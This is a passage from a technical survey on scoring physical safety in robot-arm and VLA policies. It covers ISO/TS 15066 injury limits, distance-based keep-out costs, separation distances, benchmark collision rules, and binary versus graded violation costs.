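The trapped hand requires a speed almost eight times lower. Even that speed doesn't guarantee safety, because the formula covers only the energy of the moving arm. If the motors keep pushing after contact, the force can rise past 140 newtons however slowly the gripper arrived. For trapped limbs, the specification applies only the lower force limit, without an infinite body mass. That would give 0.68 metres per second here, so Zanella and colleagues' recommendation to change the mass as well lowers the speed limit considerably.

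A small contact area can lower these speeds further. The pressure limit for the back of the weaker hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, which is stricter than the 140-newton force limit when the contact area is below about 0.74 square centimetres. At 1 square millimetre, roughly the contact area of a sharp corner, the pressure limit permits only 1.9 newtons. Zanella and colleagues say that doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the permitted speed, but this holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. For a hand, force is already the stricter limit at 1 square centimetre, so a larger area does not raise the permitted speed.

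The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, which a more exact formula takes into account:

$$m_R=\left(\mathbf{u}^{\top}J\,M^{-1}J^{\top}\,\mathbf{u}\right)^{-1}$$

The vector **u** is the direction of motion, J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point, and M describes how the arm's mass is distributed across its joints. Zanella and colleagues explain that the specification's constant mass is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but in some postures it is too low and permits an unsafe speed.

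Real collisions also depend on padding and on how the robot reacts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collision forces on two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, and compared the results with the speeds that ISO/TS 15066 permits. For robots with a soft cover, the predictions were more accurate overall when they included the cover's softness. The force after the first half-second limited the UR10e's speed in only one case, but the KUKA kept pressing after the collision. The two-mass formula alone doesn't capture this difference because it covers the force only up to the first peak.

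### Turning injury limits into costs

To train a policy, an engineer could charge for every contact with a person that exceeds a limit:

$$c=\max\left(0,\ \max\left(\frac{F}{F_{\text{limit}}},\ \frac{p}{p_{\text{limit}}}\right)-1\right)$$

F is the force on the person and p is the highest pressure. Computing this cost requires the body part, the contact area and how long the contact has lasted. A force of 350 newtons on a hand would have a cost of 0.25 if it lasted a tenth of a second and 1.5 if it lasted a second.

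A policy that learned only from this cost would have to hit simulated people many times. Penalizing speed before contact, with a cost of max(0, v/v_max − 1) whenever a person is within reach, gives an earlier signal. In the shelf example, a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second has a cost of zero near a free hand and about 1.8 near a hand that could be trapped. Because this cost depends on speed rather than force, it also avoids most of the physics engine's force errors. A simulator has exact values for J and M, so it can update the robot's effective mass at every step.

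Simulating the person is harder. In a scene that contains only an arm, some dishes and a shelf, the arm can swing past the edge of the counter at 2 metres per second without any injury cost, because nobody is there. A mannequin made of rigid shapes provides contacts labelled by body part, but the contact stiffness will be wrong unless someone sets it. The designer also has to decide where people reach and how they react. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) puts simulated people into a robot's workplace to look for hazards, which could expose a policy to situations a designer would not think to script.

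A robot that can't detect which body part is close can use the strictest limit for any body part. In the 8-kilogram example, that is the limit for the face, which is 0.14 metres per second even if the head is free to move. At that speed, an arm takes about seven seconds to travel a metre. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial installations accept this kind of lost speed, because systems that recognise body parts and places where they could be trapped are immature or too expensive. A distance rule, such as the protective separation distance, instead aims to stop the robot before it can reach the person.

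Researchers have mostly used injury measures to limit controllers, which leaves the policy's training unchanged. *On making robots understand safety* (2012), from Haddadin's line of research, relates a robot's mass, speed and shape at the point of impact to medically graded injuries. As the robot moves, a motion supervisor uses this relation to set a safe speed based on the effective mass, velocity and geometry at each possible point of contact with a person. The supervisor can slow the robot for a sharp tool, which a limit on force alone can't do. It could also sit between a VLA and the arm without retraining.

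Other controllers limit energy. An energy tank is a software budget from which the controller must draw all the energy it puts into the arm's motion. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) bases its limit on the specification's F²/(2k), which is about 0.5 joules for brief contact with a hand. Zanella and colleagues also describe a reinforcement-learning agent that learned its task under an energy limit, which the tank enforces both during training and afterwards. Zanella and colleagues warn that energy limits can still permit sudden, dangerous movements if the robot releases the energy too quickly, so some controllers also limit power.

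### Human limits applied to furniture

SafeVLA-Bench uses the same specification, ISO/TS 15066, to judge contact where no person is present. Fan and colleagues call their 200-newton limits simulator proxies for the specification and say that human proximity would require further signals and validated rules. An established number has some appeal because standardised force measures are scarce and Zhang and colleagues list them among the requirements for safer VLAs.

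The 200-newton threshold has little support as a measure of harm to furniture. The original limits mark where people start to feel pain, and a cabinet may withstand several times that force without a mark, while a wineglass may crack well below it. Fan and colleagues also treat 400 newtons as severe, borrowing the specification's factor of two as a scaling heuristic. That factor reflects how human tissue responds to short loads, and there is no reason to expect wood or glass to respond the same way.

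The number also can't serve as a force limit for contact with a person. It lies between the specification's limits for sustained and brief contact with a hand, and it is three times the limit for a face. The typical violation in Fan and colleagues' recordings lasts one to four control steps, or at most a fifth of a second, so it would count as brief contact under the specification, for which a hand's limit is 280 newtons.

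The force also changes when a hand replaces the shelf. Under the two-mass model, the 2-kilogram gripper from the earlier examples, moving at 0.5 metres per second, would hit a free hand with a peak force of about 93 newtons and a trapped hand with about 194. The same gripper hits a simulated shelf with about 100 newtons at MuJoCo's default contact setting and about 400 at a stiffer one. The movement therefore passes the 200-newton shelf check at the default setting, even though it would exceed the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand. At the stiffer setting it fails the check, even though it would be well within the limit for a free hand.

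A fixed threshold can still be used to compare how roughly two policies handle the same scene, provided the simulator settings stay the same. The comparison is more convincing if the policies rank the same at other thresholds, because the choice of threshold changes how many episodes count as unsafe. The limits for a cabinet or an egg need to come from breakage tests. For people, an engineer could calculate the force on a hand from the robot's speed and effective mass in the same recording.

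## Keep-out zones and distance costs

A distance cost rises when the arm comes too close to something, whereas a force cost stays at zero until the arm has hit it. Like a cost on speed, a distance cost also avoids most of the physics engine's force errors. But closeness is a weaker proxy for harm than force is, because most near passes do no harm.

### Signed distance and simple shapes

A distance cost starts from the signed distance, the shortest gap between two bodies' surfaces, which is negative when they overlap. Computing it for the real surface of a robot arm is slow, so designers wrap each link in a simple shape. The distance between two spheres is the distance between their centres minus both radii. A capsule, which is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end, fits a forearm better. It contains every point within a radius r of a line segment s, so the distance between two separate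 capsules is

$$d=\min_{a\in s_1,\ b\in s_2}\lVert a-b\rVert-r_1-r_2$$

*ToMPC* (2026), a controller for robot arms, represents the whole robot with simple bodies like these. It computes the shortest distance between each robot part and each obstacle, and keeps all of these distances above a minimum.

Boxes suit furniture and packaging. An axis-aligned bounding box has sides parallel to the room's axes, which makes it quick to test but a poor fit for anything at an angle. A rolling pin 30 centimetres long and 5 wide, lying diagonally on a counter, needs a square box 25 centimetres on each side, which covers about four times the pin's area. An oriented box turns with the object and avoids most of this wasted space.

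Ellipsoids fit grippers and bottles fairly well, but their exact distances are harder to compute. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) uses a shortcut. It measures along the line from the centre of the gripper's ellipsoid to the centre of a spherical obstacle, starting where the line leaves the ellipsoid. That starting point is rarely the closest point to the obstacle, so the shortcut tends to overstate the gap. The paper's ellipsoid extends 6, 12 and 11 centimetres from its centre along the three axes. If an obstacle's centre is 10 centimetres from the ellipsoid's centre along each of the first two axes, it is 5.9 centimetres from the ellipsoid's surface, but the shortcut gives 6.6. The 7-millimetre error is most of the paper's 1-centimetre safety margin.

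### Movement, workspace limits and held objects

Like a collision test, a distance check can miss what happens between steps. A gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 millimetres per step at 20 steps a second, so a fingertip that grazes a corner halfway between two steps can appear about 12 millimetres away from it. Testing the swept volume, the whole region a body passes through during a movement, solves this problem. For a sphere moving in a straight line, the swept volume is a capsule. English and colleagues check the gripper's next ten predicted positions, which reveals a collision well in advance, but they don't check the space between those positions.

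A workspace limit defines where the robot may go, the reverse of a keep-out zone. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses binary costs for both, which equal 1 when the robot comes within a set margin of an obstacle or leaves a permitted region.

Keep-out zones don't have to contain anything solid. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the keep-out pillars have no collision body, so the end of the arm can pass through them but incurs a penalty for every step inside. The designers chose this because in early runs, where a collision ended the episode, a policy trained without an extra distance term ended up colliding 100% of the time. A contact-based cost would always be zero in the empty space above a chair where a person's head might be, but a keep-out zone could cover that space.

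Picking up an object changes the robot's shape. If the gripper is 12 centimetres above a wineglass but holds a bottle that hangs 15 centimetres below it, the true signed distance to the glass is −3 centimetres. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that adjusts a VLA's actions to avoid collisions and, as motion planners do, treats the held object as part of the arm. After a grasp, the method encloses the object in a volume fixed to the hand and covers its surface with sample points, which the filter protects like points on the arm. On a real robot, the method enlarges the volume by the furthest the object might shift in the grip and trims away parts that the sensors show to be empty.

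In simulated tests, the filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes with these extra points and 76.7% without them. However, the extra points create a problem at the start of a lift, when the object is still touching the shelf. A distance cost therefore needs the same temporary exemptions as a motion planner does.

### From distance to cost

A binary cost for entering a zone doesn't show a policy whether it is getting closer to the boundary, so designers often use a linear penalty instead:

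$$c=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ d_{\text{safe}}-d)}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

Here d is the signed distance and d_safe is the margin within which the cost applies. With a margin of 5 centimetres, the cost is 0.2 for passing a glass at 4 centimetres and 0.6 at 2 centimetres. The cost is 1 for both a soft touch and a blow that shatters the glass.

*Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) uses the same penalty without the cap or the division by the margin. Removing the cap lets the cost grow with overlap, but this hardly helps measure the severity of an impact. At MuJoCo's default contact setting, the 2-kilogram gripper from the earlier examples sinks 3.7 millimetres into a shelf when it hits at 0.5 metres per second, which raises the cost only from 1 to 1.07. A stiffer contact would make the increase even smaller.

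Other formulas change how quickly the penalty rises. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes it proportional to 1/(d + ε) inside the margin, where ε is a small constant that keeps the penalty finite at contact. With ε set to 1 centimetre, the penalty at contact is three times the penalty at 2 centimetres, compared with 1.7 times under the linear penalty. The penalty jumps at the edge of the margin instead of starting from zero. It is also a sum over sample points on the end of the arm, so using more points raises the penalty for the same movement.

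*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a paper on drones, uses a cost that rises smoothly before contact and levels off when the overlap is deep, so that a few severe violations don't dominate training.

None of these formulas accounts for speed or the obstacle's material, so a cushion and a wineglass at the same distance add the same cost. Summing the cost over time can even favour faster motion. If the arm moves 20 centimetres past a glass at a clearance of 2 centimetres, the pass takes 40 control steps at 0.1 metres per second and has a total cost of 24. At 1 metre per second, it takes four steps and has a total cost of 2.4, although the faster pass is more dangerous.

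### The protective separation distance

Safety standards address speed by making the margin itself depend on it. ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance as the sum of six terms:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a person, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, stopping after another 0.25 seconds. The specification uses an assumed approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for the person unless the system measures their speed. The three sensor values in the table are invented.

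| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes (1.6 m/s × 0.35 s) | 56 cm |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake (0.5 m/s × 0.1 s) | 5 cm |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 6 cm |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 10 cm |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 5 cm |
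| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 1 cm |
| S_p | Total | 83 cm |

The person's movement makes up two thirds of the total distance. When the arm moves at 1 metre per second, it also takes longer to stop, and the distance grows to 147 centimetres. Slower perception increases the distance too, by 21 centimetres for each extra tenth of a second of reaction time at the arm's original speed.

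Glasses on a shelf don't move towards the robot, so the terms S_h and C drop out. The remaining terms add up to about 17 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second, which is still too wide for most shelves. At 0.1 metres per second, the total falls to about 7 centimetres, of which 6 are position error, so slowing down further would shorten the distance very little without better sensors.

*AnyUser* (2026), a system that lets people direct household robots with sketches, uses a similar sum to set the distance from obstacles. At 0.3 metres per second, it allows 7.5 centimetres for braking, 3 for delay and 10 for errors in depth sensing. These add up to 20.5 centimetres, but *AnyUser* gives the total as about 25 and then uses 30 to be safe.

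Many robots still use a fixed margin, which is hard to choose. *CobotGear* (2020) tested three distances at which an arm starts avoiding a person. At 10 centimetres the arm could not evade properly, and at 30 centimetres it made unnecessary detours and was delayed.

### What SafeLIBERO counts as a collision

SafeLIBERO, the benchmark researchers have used to compare many of these distance filters, doesn't score distance. *VLSA* introduced it together with a filter called AEGIS. The benchmark adds an obstacle, such as a milk carton or a wine bottle, to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two scenes, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the arm's path, and each of the 32 scenes has 50 episodes.

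AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way and fits an ellipsoid around it using depth images. It then computes a signed distance h between that ellipsoid and one around the gripper. AEGIS changes the policy's action only when h would shrink faster than 10h per second, so at a gap of 2 centimetres the gripper can approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. With AEGIS, the share of π0.5's episodes without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because toppled obstacles no longer blocked the targets.

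The collision check published with *SafeLIBERO* adds up how far the designated obstacle has moved along the three axes and reports a collision if the total exceeds 1 millimetre. It therefore reports no collision when the arm passes half a millimetre from the obstacle, leans on it without moving it, or knocks over any other object.

Later studies kept the scenes but often changed the collision rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS under the 1-millimetre rule and compared it with a filter that also guards the wrist and forearm. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, count contact with any object that isn't the target. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision. The figures from *Your Model Already Knows* are averages over the two original obstacle positions.

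| Source | What counts as a collision | π0.5 alone | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | Obstacle moves more than 1 mm at any step | 18.7% | AEGIS 77.9% |
| Agarwal | Same rule | 16.6% | AEGIS 69.3%, own filter 73.0% |
| Park and colleagues | Contact with any non-target object | 17.7% | Own filter 72.6% |
| English and colleagues | Judged from objects' final positions | 18.7% | AEGIS 77.9%, own filter 82.8% |
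| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible shapes overlap, or the obstacle moves without a recorded contact | 23.1% | AEGIS 73.0%, VLPSA 91.2% |

The baselines of 18.7% and 23.1% aren't directly comparable. Besides the collision rule, Wilkinson and colleagues changed the success criteria, supplied AEGIS with the correct obstacle instead of using its own selection, and ran all controllers at 100 steps a second instead of 20. They also let the gripper rotate, whereas the original AEGIS tests locked its orientation. The fair comparison is within their own study, where VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes and AEGIS in 73.0%. English and colleagues' comparison is weaker. Their baseline figures match those in *VLSA* to the decimal, but their filter took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS located them with cameras.

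The collision rule matters more for a filtered policy than for π0.5 alone, because π0.5 tends to hit things hard. In Agarwal's tests, its collisions moved the obstacle by a median of 148 millimetres, so almost any definition would count them. The collisions that remain with a filter are lighter. In tests with moving obstacles, the simulator recorded contact between robot and obstacle in 82% of the unfiltered policy's collisions, but in only 48% of those with Agarwal's filter. In some of the collisions without recorded contact, a held object may have pushed the obstacle.

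Wilkinson and colleagues ignore contacts in which MuJoCo's oversized collision shapes touch but the visible objects don't. This is reasonable, but it benefits VLPSA most. They found real overlap in 89% of the VLA's collisions and only 41% of VLPSA's. If those shares apply to the whole benchmark, counting every recorded contact would lower VLPSA's avoidance rate to about 79%. The ranking looks more reliable than the percentage, because every statistically clear difference between the methods remained under the original 1-millimetre rule.

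VLPSA avoided more collisions than AEGIS but did not safely complete more tasks. It completed 52.1% of episodes without a collision, compared with 54.4% for AEGIS, a difference within the margin of error. The additional collision avoidance mostly replaced completed tasks that involved a collision with failed tasks that did not. This trade-off is good when the robot is working near a person's face but poor when it is working among plastic cups.

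### Zones built from camera depth

A real robot has to estimate the zone's position. Agarwal fitted ellipsoids from simulated depth images and found a median error of 2.1 centimetres in their centres. If the estimate can be off by 2 centimetres, a measured gap of 2 centimetres could be anything from 0 to 4 centimetres. With a 5-centimetre margin, the linear cost could then be anything from 1 to 0.2.

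A filter can tolerate some error in the zone's position. Shifting the zone by 2.5 centimetres preserved 92% of the filter's benefit, and shifting it by 5 centimetres preserved 73%. But when the obstacle moved 5 centimetres and the zone did not, only 28% remained. A small physical arm with a depth camera and a tracked zone touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

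Occlusion causes larger errors, because a camera sees only the side of an object that faces it. *VLSA* adds a second depth camera behind the scene. It also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove noise, but says that such aggressive filtering can leave the ellipsoid too small to cover the obstacle. The arm can also block the view. Park and colleagues freeze an object's estimated position while the arm hides it, which works only if the object stays still.

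The arm also appears in its own depth images, and a filter that treated it as an obstacle would steer the arm away from itself. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore discard depth readings within a little over 2 centimetres of the arm. As a result, an object that comes this close disappears from the map when the risk of collision is highest.

Transparent objects are a particular problem in a kitchen. Depth cameras often measure the distance to the wall behind clear glass instead of to the glass itself, or return no reading. The map that Wilkinson and colleagues use on their real robot marks a cell as empty when the sensors detect only surfaces well beyond it, so a clear wineglass could disappear from the map. SafeLIBERO doesn't test for this because its simulated depth images don't have these errors.

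Keep-out zones that are too large can prevent the robot from reaching its goal. The smallest ellipsoid around an upright can 12 centimetres tall rises 4.4 centimetres above the lid, so the arm has to make a detour over empty space. Adding a 5-centimetre margin on each side also means that a glass 8 centimetres wide needs an 18-centimetre gap between its neighbours. In Agarwal's tests, the share of episodes that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with a filter covering the gripper, wrist and forearm.

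The filter must also let the robot reach its target. Park and colleagues use the network's internal attention to identify the object the policy is reaching for, then remove that object from the list of obstacles. If the attention doesn't clearly identify a target, they treat everything as an obstacle, which is safe but can block the grasp. Wilkinson and colleagues detect the target and its destination, and clear the box around each from the map. The filter then no longer protects other objects inside those boxes, such as a wineglass just behind the bowl.

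## Binary violations and graded severity

SafeLIBERO uses a binary collision cost, so it counts one collision whether the robot nudges a wine bottle by 2 millimetres or sweeps it across the table. A graded cost would also measure how far the bottle moved. Limits on force, distance, tilt and torque can all be scored either way, and the choice changes what a training budget permits and which policies look safest in a benchmark.

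### Four costs from one force reading

Suppose a designer adopts the 200-newton limit that Fan and colleagues use. If F is the peak force in a control step and L is the limit, four simple costs are

$$c_{\text{binary}}=\mathbf{1}[F>L],\qquad c_{\text{excess}}=\max(0,\ F-L),\qquad c_{\text{clipped}}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ F-L)}{\Delta}\right),\qquad c_{\text{raw}}=F$$

The indicator **1**[F > L] equals 1 when the force exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. If the designer sets the scale Δ to 200 newtons, the clipped cost reaches its maximum at 400 newtons.

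| Peak force | Binary | Excess | Clipped excess | Raw force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 199 N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 199 |
| 201 N | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 201 |
| 500 N | 1 | 300 | 1 | 500 |

The binary cost changes between 199 and 201 newtons, a difference far smaller than the likely error in a simulated force, but is the same at 201 and 500 newtons. The excess cost barely changes between 199 and 201 newtons and is much higher at 500. The clipped cost rises with force just above the limit, as the excess cost does, but stays constant from 400 newtons upwards. Of the four costs, only raw force differs between 50 and 199 newtons, but it also penalizes an ordinary grip. SafeVLA trains on binary costs, while DamageSim's formula for lost health is an excess cost.

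### What a budget permits

A budget on a binary cost limits how often violations occur. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) derive this for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The expected total cost is the number of steps multiplied by the probability of a violation at a randomly chosen step. In a 200-step episode, a budget of 2 lets the robot exceed the limit in 1% of steps on average. With a discount factor, later steps count for less throughout this calculation.

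A designer can choose that 1% without knowing how the policy behaves, which is harder with other costs. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained policy to learn the normal range of costs.

A budget on excess force limits the number of newtons above the threshold, summed over steps. With a threshold of 200 newtons and an average budget of 3 newtons of excess per episode, the policy can reach 201 newtons in three steps of every episode, or 500 newtons in one step of every hundredth episode. A binary budget of 0.01 would allow one violation per hundred episodes, whatever its size.

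Clipping limits how much of the budget one step can use. A budget of 0.01 on the clipped cost permits two steps at 201 newtons in every episode, or one step at 400 newtons in every hundred episodes. A step at 4,000 newtons uses no more of the budget than one at 400. This protects training from a single absurd simulator reading, but it also gives a real disaster the same cost as an ordinary hard impact.

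A budget on raw force suits only contacts that the robot should avoid altogether, so it works poorly for tasks that need contact. With an average budget of 3 newtons per episode, for example, the robot could touch something at 50 newtons for only one step in about every 17 episodes.

Designers can combine the two kinds of budget. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), on legged robots, limits the probability of undesirable events and, separately, the average of physical quantities such as a foot's speed while it touches the ground. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) uses an indicator for the robot's body hitting the floor and requires the probability of a hit to be zero. At a budget of zero, the binary, excess and clipped costs permit the same policies, because each is zero only if the force never exceeds the limit. The form of the cost then affects only how easily training finds such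 a policy.

### Audits, errors and trade-offs

Binary costs are easy to audit because a person can tell from a video whether an object moved, though not how much force was applied. Fan and colleagues labelled 40 attempts from video in a small test on a low-cost real arm without calibrated force sensing. In 4 of the 26 successful attempts, the robot had let the target slip or drop too early. The videos gave no calibrated measure of how severe any violation was.

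Binary costs are less sensitive to force errors than graded costs when most violations are far above the limit. With a limit of 200 newtons, if a simulator reports 250 newtons for a blow that should read 500, the binary cost is still 1, but the excess falls from 300 to 50. Near the limit, the binary cost is more sensitive. A reading of 210 newtons instead of 190 changes it from 0 to 1, while the excess rises only from 0 to 10.

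A binary cost is the same for small and large violations, so it does not train a policy to keep them small. If a stiff drawer takes 210 newtons to open, which is over the limit, pulling at 600 newtons incurs the same cost. A binary cost also slows learning, because it is least informative for the policies that use the most force. Suppose a policy's peak force varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 50 newtons. When training lowers the average from 500 to 400 newtons, practically every attempt still exceeds the limit, so the binary cost barely changes. When the average falls from 220 to 210 newtons, the share of attempts that violate the limit drops from about 66% to 58%.

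An excess cost gives no more warning below the limit than a binary cost, since both are zero at 199 newtons. A designer who wants a warning can start the graded cost at, say, 150 newtons, but it will then penalize some acceptable contact.

*CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, is a training method for legged robots that illustrates both forms. When the robot breaks a limit, the policy may lose all the reward it could still have earned in that episode, although the simulation carries on. *CaT* (2024) describes a simple version in which any violation ends the reward, then replaces it with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) writes that probability as

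$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here c_i⁺ is the excess over limit i, c_i^max is a smoothed measure of the largest recent violations of that limit, and p_i^max is the highest probability the designer allows. The formula gives a clipped excess whose scale shrinks as the policy improves. If the largest violations exceed the limit by 400 newtons, an excess of 100 newtons gives a quarter of the maximum probability. Once the largest violations exceed it by only 100 newtons, the same excess gives the full maximum. The signal stays useful throughout training, but scores from the beginning and end of training are not comparable.

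Graded costs also allow a policy to accept small violations in exchange for more reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that under *CaT*'s method, a slight violation carries only a slight chance of losing the reward, so the best policy will generally keep some violations. With a limit of 200 newtons, a fixed scale of 200 newtons and a maximum probability of 1, pressing at 201 newtons carries a 0.5% chance. If pressing that hard raises the remaining reward by 1%, the policy gains by breaking the limit. This may be acceptable when the robot is pressing on a cupboard door, but not when it is pressing on a person's eye.

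A method can use binary and graded signals for different purposes. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a predictor of future violations. For graded costs, it proposes training the predictor only on whether each cost is positive, while still using the original costs to set the multiplier that weighs safety against reward. The predictor would then learn when violations are likely but not how severe they are.

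### Experiments that come close to a comparison

No published experiment appears to compare binary and graded versions of the same contact cost by training the same robot-arm policy on each with the same algorithm. The closest results are indirect and mixed.

*ContactRL* (2025) trained an arm for tasks that involve contact with people. When the arm was rewarded only for reaching the target, contact force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. Adding a force-safety term cut this to 13% without lengthening the task, and further terms for jerky motion and proximity cut it to 0.2%. The comparison varied only the weights of the reward terms, so it can't show whether a yes-or-no penalty would have worked as well.

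Fan and colleagues compared binary with graded information by training π0.5 further by imitation on two sets of 686 safe successes. They chose one set at random from the episodes that broke no rule, which requires only binary labels. They chose the other by ranking safe episodes by their smallest margin to any limit, which requires graded information. The resulting policies were safe in 86.0% and 86.5% of test episodes, a difference of one episode in 200. The ranked set lowered a measure of average severity from 0.113 to 0.091, but each figure comes from a single training run.

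Another of their methods sorted attempts into good and bad using a score that included severity, then trained the policy with those two labels. The resulting policy had more severe violations than the original. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe successes, which needs only binary labels, gave their best results. Adding severity information therefore doesn't guarantee a safer policy, but these results don't show that it is harmful, because the methods also differed in their data and objectives.

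Results for simpler simulated agents are just as mixed. *AutoCost* (2023) replaced an indicator cost with one that applies to every step towards the nearest hazard. With this denser cost, the CPO algorithm quickly learned to avoid all violations but performed worse on the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a safety mechanism used a flawed model of a simulated point robot's motion to override its risky actions. With a sparse cost, violations accumulated and training became unstable, while a shaped cost led to far fewer violations. That experiment used the cost inside the overriding mechanism rather than as a penalty or a budget.

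*COP-Q* (2026) reports unstable training on a simulated hopper and humanoid when the safety signal was binary and rarely changed. The explanation is partly specific to its algorithm, which relies on disagreement between several cost estimates and gets little information when they agree.

The cleanest comparison comes from image recognition, where *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects. Some models received a continuous reward based on how much their box overlapped the correct one, while others received a binary reward for passing an overlap threshold. All did about equally well at the easiest test threshold, but the models with binary rewards fell behind when the test required more overlap than their training threshold. By analogy, a policy trained to keep contact force under 200 newtons may do poorly when a customer's plates require a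 limit of 100. An excess cost that starts at 200 newtons would have the same problem, because it is also zero below that limit.

### OmniGuide's any-touch flag

The strictest binary contact cost sets the limit close to zero. *OmniGuide* (Song, Le and colleagues, 2026) steers a VLA's actions during a task by pushing its planned path away from obstacles and pulling it towards targets. It tests collision avoidance on RoboCasa tasks, keeps their definition of success, and counts an episode as unsafe if the robot's body hits static furniture at least once.

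Song and colleagues tested collision guidance, which steers five points on the robot away from obstacles, on a task in which the robot turns a sink spout. Without guidance, the VLA succeeded in 76% of episodes, but only 8% of episodes were free of collisions. With guidance, 62% were free of collisions and success fell to 66%. The collision flag is therefore a useful measure for a method meant to avoid touching furniture.

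The binary flag is much less useful for ranking ordinary policies in a cramped kitchen. If 92% of episodes already count as unsafe, a policy that halves its contact forces but still brushes the counter will get almost the same score. For this reason, Fan and colleagues leave their own version of the flag unscored. Their 200-newton rules separate light contact from hard impacts, but they also treat all forces above the limit alike.

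### The Violation Severity Index

To measure what happens above the limit, Fan and colleagues built the Violation Severity Index (VSI). For a rule with an upper limit L, they find the signed margin ρ between the limit and the largest value that the measured signal x reaches. They then divide any overshoot by a fixed scale and clip the result at 1:

$$\rho=L-\max_t x(t),\qquad z=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=S-L$$

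S is the severe anchor, the value at which a violation counts as clearly serious. For force, the limit is 200 newtons and S is 400, so Δ is 200. A peak of 201 newtons has a margin of −1 and a severity z of 1/200, or 0.005. A peak of 500 newtons has a margin of −300, which gives 300/200 = 1.5, clipped to 1. Contact between parts of the arm has no natural size, so any such contact scores 1.

An episode's score is its highest z among the rules that apply, and a policy's VSI is the average score over all episodes, counting safe episodes as zero. The VSI therefore equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average severity. On RoboCasa-365, π0 was unsafe in 55.9% of episodes and π0.5 in 48.8%. Their VSIs of 0.318 and 0.195 imply average severities of 0.57 and 0.40 in those episodes. π0's violations were more frequent and more severe than π0.5's, although π0 had the lowest success-but-unsafe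 rate of the nine policies. That rate is misleadingly low because π0 completed only 32.4% of its attempts and so had fewer successes that could be unsafe.

Clipping removes a good deal of information. In LIBERO, 17.9% of episodes were unsafe successes, and 7.1% of all episodes were unsafe successes with the maximum score. The index therefore doesn't show whether the violation was just severe or many times worse for about 40% of the unsafe successes. On RoboCasa-365, the share was about 18%.

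Averaging also lets many slight violations equal one severe one. A policy that reaches 201 newtons in every episode has a VSI of 0.005. A policy that is safe in 199 episodes and hits something at 500 or even 5,000 newtons in the 200th has the same VSI. An owner of wineglasses would probably prefer the first policy. Reporting the share of unsafe episodes alongside the VSI distinguishes the two, because that share is 100% for the first policy and 0.5% for the second.

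### Comparing millimetres with newtons

A cost that combines several rules needs a way to compare their units. If a designer adds newtons and metres directly, 1 newton of excess force outweighs 5 millimetres of excess displacement by 200 to 1. If the displacement is in millimetres instead, it outweighs the force by 5 to 1. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that *CaT*'s method avoids this problem by scaling each violation by its recent maximum. The method also takes the largest scaled violation instead of the sum, so a designer can add a rule without retuning the others.

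The VSI also takes the largest value, but it uses fixed anchors. For a bystander object, the limit is 5 millimetres of movement and the severe anchor is 10, so moving a salt shaker 10 millimetres scores 1, the same as a 400-newton blow. Above the limits, each extra millimetre counts as much as 40 extra newtons.

This can't be an exchange rate for harm. Sliding the shaker 10 millimetres across the middle of a counter does no damage, while 400 newtons would very likely shatter a wineglass. At the edge of the counter, the same slide could send the shaker to the floor, and a cast-iron pan might take 400 newtons without a mark. The exchange rate also changes with the limit. Fan and colleagues list an alternative displacement limit of 2 centimetres, with an anchor at 5 centimetres. With those values, the 10-millimetre slide scores 0 instead of 1, and each millimetre above the limit counts as much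 as about 7 newtons.

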